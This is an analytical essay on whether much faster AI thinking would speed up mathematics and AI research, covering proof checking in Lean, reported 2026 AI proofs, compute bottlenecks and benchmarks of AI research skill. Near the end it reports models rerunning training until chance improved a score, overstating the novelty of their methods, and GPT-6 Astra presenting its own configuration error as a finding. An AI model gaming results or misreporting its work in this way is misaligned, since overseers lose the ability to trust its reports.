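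An automatic proof checker such as Lean makes speed much more useful. In First Proof, a test held in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten research problems, but only two held up when experts read them, The Sociable reports. A machine that made such mistakes a million times faster would produce far more wrong proofs than experts could read. With Lean, it could reject the wrong ones itself and keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof.

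Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though not the proof. The definitions can be long. When the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, they took up about 5,600 lines.

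### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

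About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that had no code because of a sign error, and 14 other proofs needed repairs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One of the problems, Lech's multiplicity conjecture in algebra, had been open since 1960.

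On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which dates from 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which *n* yes-or-no choices must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis said the time must still grow as 2^(cn), for some constant *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no such constant exists. An internal Claude model discovered the method. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (2026) points out that the result does not settle whether P equals NP, the bigger question of whether puzzles like this have a truly fast solution.

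The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a known estimate. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had proved a weaker version, in which the difference is at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly x^(1/2). When *x* is 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

In August, a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it found a related result, which Anthropic's mathematicians then examined. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It took months of repeated work under his guidance (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann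 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards the final one, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and volunteers confirmed in one day that it is correct (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

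| Problem | How long it was open | The AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Lech's conjecture | 66 years | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, if it was typical |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 years | Core discovery on 16 October, release on 26 October |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Months, with a mathematician |

*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives the date of the core discovery in the second row. The date shows how quickly the discovery became a published proof, but not how long the model had searched beforehand.

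### What the ratios measure

Sixty-six years is about 190,000 times as long as three hours, but that ratio is a poor measure of thinking speed. Nobody worked on Lech's conjecture day and night for 66 years, and the model could use everything that mathematicians had published in the meantime. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, finds that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so a fast thinker in 1976 would have had to invent all of that first.

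The three-hour figure also excludes failed attempts. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August, for less than $2,000 each, it didn't say how many others it had tried, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. If all 4,000 attempts in the October figures averaged three hours, the model spent roughly 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each problem with any progress and 51 for each full solution.

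These hours also do not measure elapsed time. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 1.1 million in three hours, so producing 20 million in that time would require a much faster model or many streams of text at once.

It would be fairer to compare the model's hours with the hours a person would need. Contributors to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need to have an even chance of solving each one. Their answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, or from about 40 to 20,000 working hours. If OpenAI's problems were similar, 32 hours per success would mean a thinking speedup of roughly 1 to 600. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how hard a problem was for people until someone has solved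 it. No speedup can be calculated for the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress.

### Blind search and good ideas

Some of those failures might have become successes with more time, and how much more time depends on how the model searches. Suppose that a proof is a chain of steps, with ten possible next steps at every point. A machine that chooses blindly has to search through 10^d chains to find a proof with *d* steps. If it runs a million times faster, it can search 10⁶ × 10^d = 10^(d+6) chains in the same time, which adds only six steps, as with a laboratory that runs every possible follow-up experiment at once. In general, a speedup of *s* adds log *s* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the number of options at each step.

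A machine that checks a million chains a second would take about three million years to search blindly for a 20-step proof with ten options at each step. A machine a million times faster would take about three years. But if the slower machine could tell which two of the ten options were worth trying at each step, it would have only 2²⁰ chains to search, about a million, and would finish in about a second.

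3-SAT works in much the same way. A computer that tries every combination can handle only 20 more yes-or-no choices if it becomes a million times faster. A better algorithm beats any fixed increase in speed once a puzzle is large enough, but that size can be enormous. According to Voss, Anthropic's method becomes faster than trying everything only when a puzzle has more than 10^10000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

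Neither mathematicians nor language models search blindly, and what a model can solve depends a great deal on the quality of its ideas. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, worked for years on a problem and solved half of it in 2016. In the summer of 2026 he tried the model GPT-5.5 on the other half and made no progress. About a month later, OpenAI's newer model Astra solved it. GPT-5.5 might have solved it with a million times as much thinking, but in this case the solution came from a better model.

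This doesn't refute the millionfold claim, which assumes that the machine thinks as well as people do. Suppose that a thousand mathematicians had worked full time on number theory ever since 1859. The machine would do those 167,000 person-years of work in two months, including inventing all the theories that people invented along the way, and would reach the Riemann hypothesis as directly as they did. But the search example is relevant to further progress, because if each new theorem is ten times as hard to find as the one before, another million years of human-quality thinking may produce far less than a million times as much new mathematics as one year does.

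### The time it takes to check a proof

The only part of a mathematical project that resembles an experiment is running a program, and proof checkers take time to run. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists how long each test of Alpöge's proof took. The checker nanoda needed 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and con-leche needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, those waits would last about 53 and 6 subjective years.

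Suppose people needed 100 days of thinking to produce a proof of this size, followed by one run of con-leche. The machine would think for 8.6 seconds and then wait 195 seconds for the checker, so the research would go about 42,000 times faster. Checking would take 96 per cent of the machine's time. It could start on the next theorem while it waited, but it would risk building on a mistake.

That limit could also change. Joachim Breitner began working on new ideas for checkers in the summer of 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes the checker con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs and was ready just in time for Alpöge's code. It was more than eight times as fast as nanoda on that code. Checkers can also test separate parts of a proof in parallel, and this proof has 175,187 parts.

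Before language models, writing a proof in a form that a computer could check was the slow part. The engineers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long proving that it worked as designing and programming it, according to Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*. AI systems now do this work on a large scale. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how a reference work of about 7,500 pages became 16 million lines of code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks Alpöge's proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have written.

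The faster an AI system writes proofs, the more computing power is needed to check them. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a million times as many proofs would take about a million times as much computing power, unless the proofs became shorter or the checkers more efficient.

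### Questions that no proof can settle

Faster thinking can't answer every mathematical question. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent list of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could generate, there are statements nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all decimal numbers. By 1963 Gödel and the American mathematician Paul Cohen had shown that mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove it from the standard axioms. A fast thinker could have discovered that too, and could propose a new axiom that settles the hypothesis, but mathematicians would still have to decide whether to accept the axiom.

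Some problems also have no general method for a faster machine to find. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a whole-number solution. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts extends this result to solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues say that question had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions in the required form. The model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. A faster machine can still solve more individual equations.

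These limits rarely hinder ordinary research. Mathematicians have kept proving theorems since 1931, and most of the open problems they care about probably have answers.

### Seventeen million lines and human readers

Alpöge did not publish a human-readable version of the Riemann proof. His attempts to write one grew to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At ten pages an hour, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read them. A hundred mathematicians could divide the pages and finish in six weeks, but none of them would have read the whole argument.

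According to Torres's summary, the Quanta journalist Konstantin Kakaes thinks many mathematicians will probably accept the proof before anyone understands it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Shorter proofs can be distilled much faster. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs of that refutation within days. Even so, the website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

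Whether this slows research depends on who chooses the next question. Suppose that people need 100 days to prove a theorem and then two years to understand it well enough to know what to ask next. A machine that found the proof instantly would shorten the cycle from 830 days to 730, a research speedup of 1.14. If the machine also chose the questions, it could move on at once, and the two years would delay only the people who wanted to follow its work. It could also spend a thousand subjective years rewriting the 250,000 pages to explain them better. That would take less than nine hours and might produce something a graduate student could learn in a year.

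### Proofs and progress

Leech and colleagues suggest that 6 October 2026 may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. Counting results is a crude way to judge that, because one theorem can make many others unnecessary. The mathematician Frank Calegari called OpenAI's weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis a result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Six weeks later, a proof of the full hypothesis replaced that result, which four other manuscripts in the same release had cited.

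For some purposes, a correct proof is enough. Langley makes this point about software, where users want to know that a program works and have no reason to read the proof. The same is true of an engineer using a theorem. Many mathematicians want more, and Aaronson writes that they "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Terence Tao describes a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only as code, and places the Riemann proof at the code end. Hariharan distinguishes verifying a proof from "canonising" it, and gives a project on sphere packing as an example of canonising. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people study the major results that AI has produced.

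Mathematics had a small-scale version of this problem in the 1970s. William Thurston proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers, faster than others could absorb them. Within a few years people were advising students to stay out of the subject because they thought he was solving all its open problems. Thurston wrote in 1994 that plenty of interesting questions had remained, and that mathematicians want understanding more than a collection of answers. When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more of his time on lectures and notes that taught others his way of thinking, and that field grew.

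## AI research: experiments that run on computer chips

A mathematician needs computers mainly to check proofs, but an AI researcher also needs them for experiments. To test a new training method, the researcher trains a model with it and measures how well the model does. Nothing has to grow or cool down, and a clever researcher can often rewrite the program to run faster. But the experiment occupies scarce chips while it runs, and training one of the largest models can take months. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would experience a three-month run as a wait of 250,000 years.

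Extra chips shorten a training run only up to a point, because part of the work is serial. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives the example of a small language model trained on 500 million tokens, in batches of 256 passages of 512 tokens each. Chips can process all the passages in a batch in parallel. But each batch changes the model's weights, and the next batch has to start from the new weights, so the run has about 3,800 serial steps. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more per step.

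### Three companies with the same computing power

A 2025 post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, first estimates how much slow human researchers would lose, then uses that to estimate how much fast AI researchers would gain. It describes three hypothetical companies that each have the same total amount of computation, equal to 10 million years on one H100, a graphics processor widely used in AI.

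| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median | Today's mix | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. SlowCorp can run as many experiments, but its staff have only a week to plan them and interpret the results. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most five weeks, a tenth of its year, to match what SlowCorp achieved. According to the post, if so much less staff time makes a company at least ten times less productive, a similar increase should make it at least ten times more productive. The post's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a factor of 20.

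AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. It has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp for the same experiments. If thinking and experiments have equal weight in the elasticity formula, getting 20 times the research from that labour requires an elasticity of about 0.89. This is near the upper end of the range needed for tenfold to hundredfold speedups.

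The post says that gains and losses may not mirror each other. Because large teams duplicate work, the post makes SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. People also waste much of a single week getting started, which makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. And a company may depend mainly on its few best researchers, in which case improving the rest would help less than losing the best would hurt.

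A more serious asymmetry is that losing labour can slow research much more than gaining labour speeds it up. The post compares research to growing wheat, where a farmer who loses most of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water adds little. A company that divides its budget well between staff and chips is in the same position. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights, cutting labour to 1/250 would make research about 125 times slower, while multiplying it by 250 would only double the pace. SlowCorp would do terribly even if extra labour helped this little, so its failure is weak evidence about AutomatedCorp.

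According to the post, today's balance is probably not so special. Computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised images, and the added power remained useful even though the number of researchers grew far less. The post also describes imaginary aliens who have the same chips but think 50 times slower than people. If they asked whether thinking at human speed would help them much, most people would say yes. Unless someone can show that the returns happen to run out at human speed, we should expect a similar gain from thinking 50 times faster than people do.

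One commenter replied that SlowCorp would fail partly because its methods were developed under different conditions. Each of its researchers would have 625,000 H100s and no idea how to use them. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have automated its experiments long ago, and might do much better. AutomatedCorp has no matching advantage, so this part of SlowCorp's handicap should be left out of the comparison. The commenter could not guess how fast a company used to SlowCorp's conditions would be, and I suspect nobody else could either.

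### Small experiments and large ones

Other readers thought the post was wrong to use growth in computing power as a measure of how many useful experiments companies can run. Many ideas that improve a small model do nothing for a large one, so companies test them again at close to full size. The largest models have grown along with the supply of chips. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as those models, companies may be able to run no more of them today than in 2012. In that case, the ten-millionfold growth in computing power doesn't show that researchers can cope with far more experiments.

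The reply in the discussion was that some lessons from small models do carry over. For example, researchers first tested the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, at a much smaller scale. AutomatedCorp could also settle for a final model about a thousandth of the size it could otherwise train, and run many experiments near that size. That would set it back by roughly four years' worth of progress in methods, which might be worthwhile if progress became 20 times faster.

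The critic found this plan plausible but doubted that small experiments could have led to some of the most important advances. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, was probably too weak to learn to use tools or reason through a hard problem, so a researcher who tried to teach it would have seen no improvement, however good the method was. Thinking longer about GPT-2 is a poor substitute for training a larger model when making such discoveries. A small test may be enough for other discoveries, such as a way to run the same calculation faster on a chip.

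### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity between research labour and computing. They estimated staff numbers, salaries and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If chips can easily replace staff, a company will use many more of them per employee as they get cheaper relative to salaries. The equation for this is

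ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where *K* is the computing power used for research, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average salary, *r* is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity.

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking and computing can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

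A made-up example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. The elasticity for computing is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. Now suppose the largest models also take 100 times as much computing to train. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much relative to a salary, but the company can still run only as many per employee as before, so the elasticity for experiments is zero.

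The result depends heavily on which of these models is used. With equal weights, a millionfold increase in thinking would produce about 320,000 times as much research at an elasticity of 2.58, but no extra research at an elasticity of zero.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right. The first has better data, but if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. The second has weaker data because Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training, for 2024, and assumed the same one-to-three ratio for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they couldn't test what happens when that number changes. The whole analysis rests on 27 observations, each covering one company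 in one year.

Their second model leaves room for a clever researcher to get more from the same chips. If experiments a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed, but a fast thinker that learned to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller experiments could keep increasing it, and so run more useful experiments on the same chips each year.

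Newer theoretical work doesn't resolve the conflict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution below one between research tasks and leaves shortages of computing for experiments out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists such shortages as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data and computing for training. Epoch AI (2025) pointed out that this debate needs experiments. A company could, for example, give similar teams very different numbers of chips and compare their progress.

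### When the research improves the researcher

Unlike research in other fields, AI research can improve the AI systems that do it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what happens once AI systems can do all the research at an AI company. It holds the number of chips fixed, so progress comes only from better software, which makes the AI researchers more capable or lets the company run more of them.

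The model's result depends on three guesses. The first is how much full automation speeds up software progress initially, which Forethought puts at 2 to 32 times. The second is *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort to date doubles, which it puts between 0.4 and 3.6. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit. Forethought runs the model many times with different values from these ranges. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that AI would make more than three years of progress at the recent pace in less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

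Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of software doubles the research effort per month, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At an *r* of 1.2, the middle of Forethought's range, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over six months. At an *r* of 0.8, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the one before, and ten would take about two years.

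Forethought accounts for scarce experiments by lowering its guesses for the initial speedup and for *r*, but it sets no ceiling on what extra thinking can achieve with the same chips. An elasticity below one would impose a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling is a factor of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 512 at 0.9. Whitfill and Wu's model rules out endless acceleration in both cases, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. But at 0.9, a company could fit many years of progress into one year before it noticed the limit.

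### Forty hours on one chip

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures how much choosing experiments well can save. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and interprets the result. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes the program and runs it on one H100 GPU. The Coder is the same in every run, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

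Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

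Suppose an expert used all 120 hours. A machine that made the same choices but did the thinking and programming instantly would need only the 40 hours of computing, so it would finish three times faster. If it chose as well as Opus 5.5, it would need 17 hours and finish about seven times faster. Most of any further speedup would have to come from better choices, faster programs or more chips.

The researchers also tested directly whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to make numerical predictions and to decide in advance when to stop a failing run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53 per cent, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking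 may not have improved efficiency at all.

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score will equal the last one and the smallest error possible. Some error is unavoidable because training involves chance, so repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. Even a perfect predictor would need to run some experiments more than once to tell a small improvement from luck. Current models are worse at this than the best human experts, who first measured the random variation and then ignored any improvement smaller than it.

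TasteVal's tasks are easier than research usually is, because somebody else has already chosen the problem and each task has a clear score that takes minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Every component already existed in the literature, but the same was true of the human experts' submissions. Combining known methods well seems to be enough to win with 40 hours on one chip.

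The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they use, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Newer models therefore reach a given result much sooner, but the best result they can reach improves more slowly.

Better choices of experiments might keep AI research accelerating, depending on how much of the research people still do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's reported contribution to research is growing at only about 60 per cent of the rate needed for self-sustaining progress, but their estimate leaves out the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that adding the trend from TasteVal would make up the difference across most of the plausible range if AI did all the research. If a third of spending still went to human researchers,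 progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range. Even there, it could not do so once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because their tasks are far smaller than a leading company's experiments.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the researchers' paper and couldn't use the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of computing, 75 times as much as a run in TasteVal.

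Owen and Bye compared Sol with the human method after similar training times and found that Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated how new their methods were. Thinking a million times faster would not correct this behaviour, and could make it harder for people to find the real results.

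Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of the method. A model that knew the idea still needed further experiments to make it work. The test covers only one technique, and it rates the models on something few human researchers achieve, so a model that fails could still be useful to a research team.

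Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, analysing data centres and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, and one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements for human work. These models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding. Mantell and Stewart report that models fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. A fast thinker would need these skills to get by with fewer experiments.

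When nobody checks an experiment, an AI system can mistake its own error for a result. GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial of other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A faster system would have reached the wrong conclusion sooner, but it would also have had plenty of time to inspect the failed runs if it had thought to.

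Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two in its title, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

These weaknesses may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI has already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.
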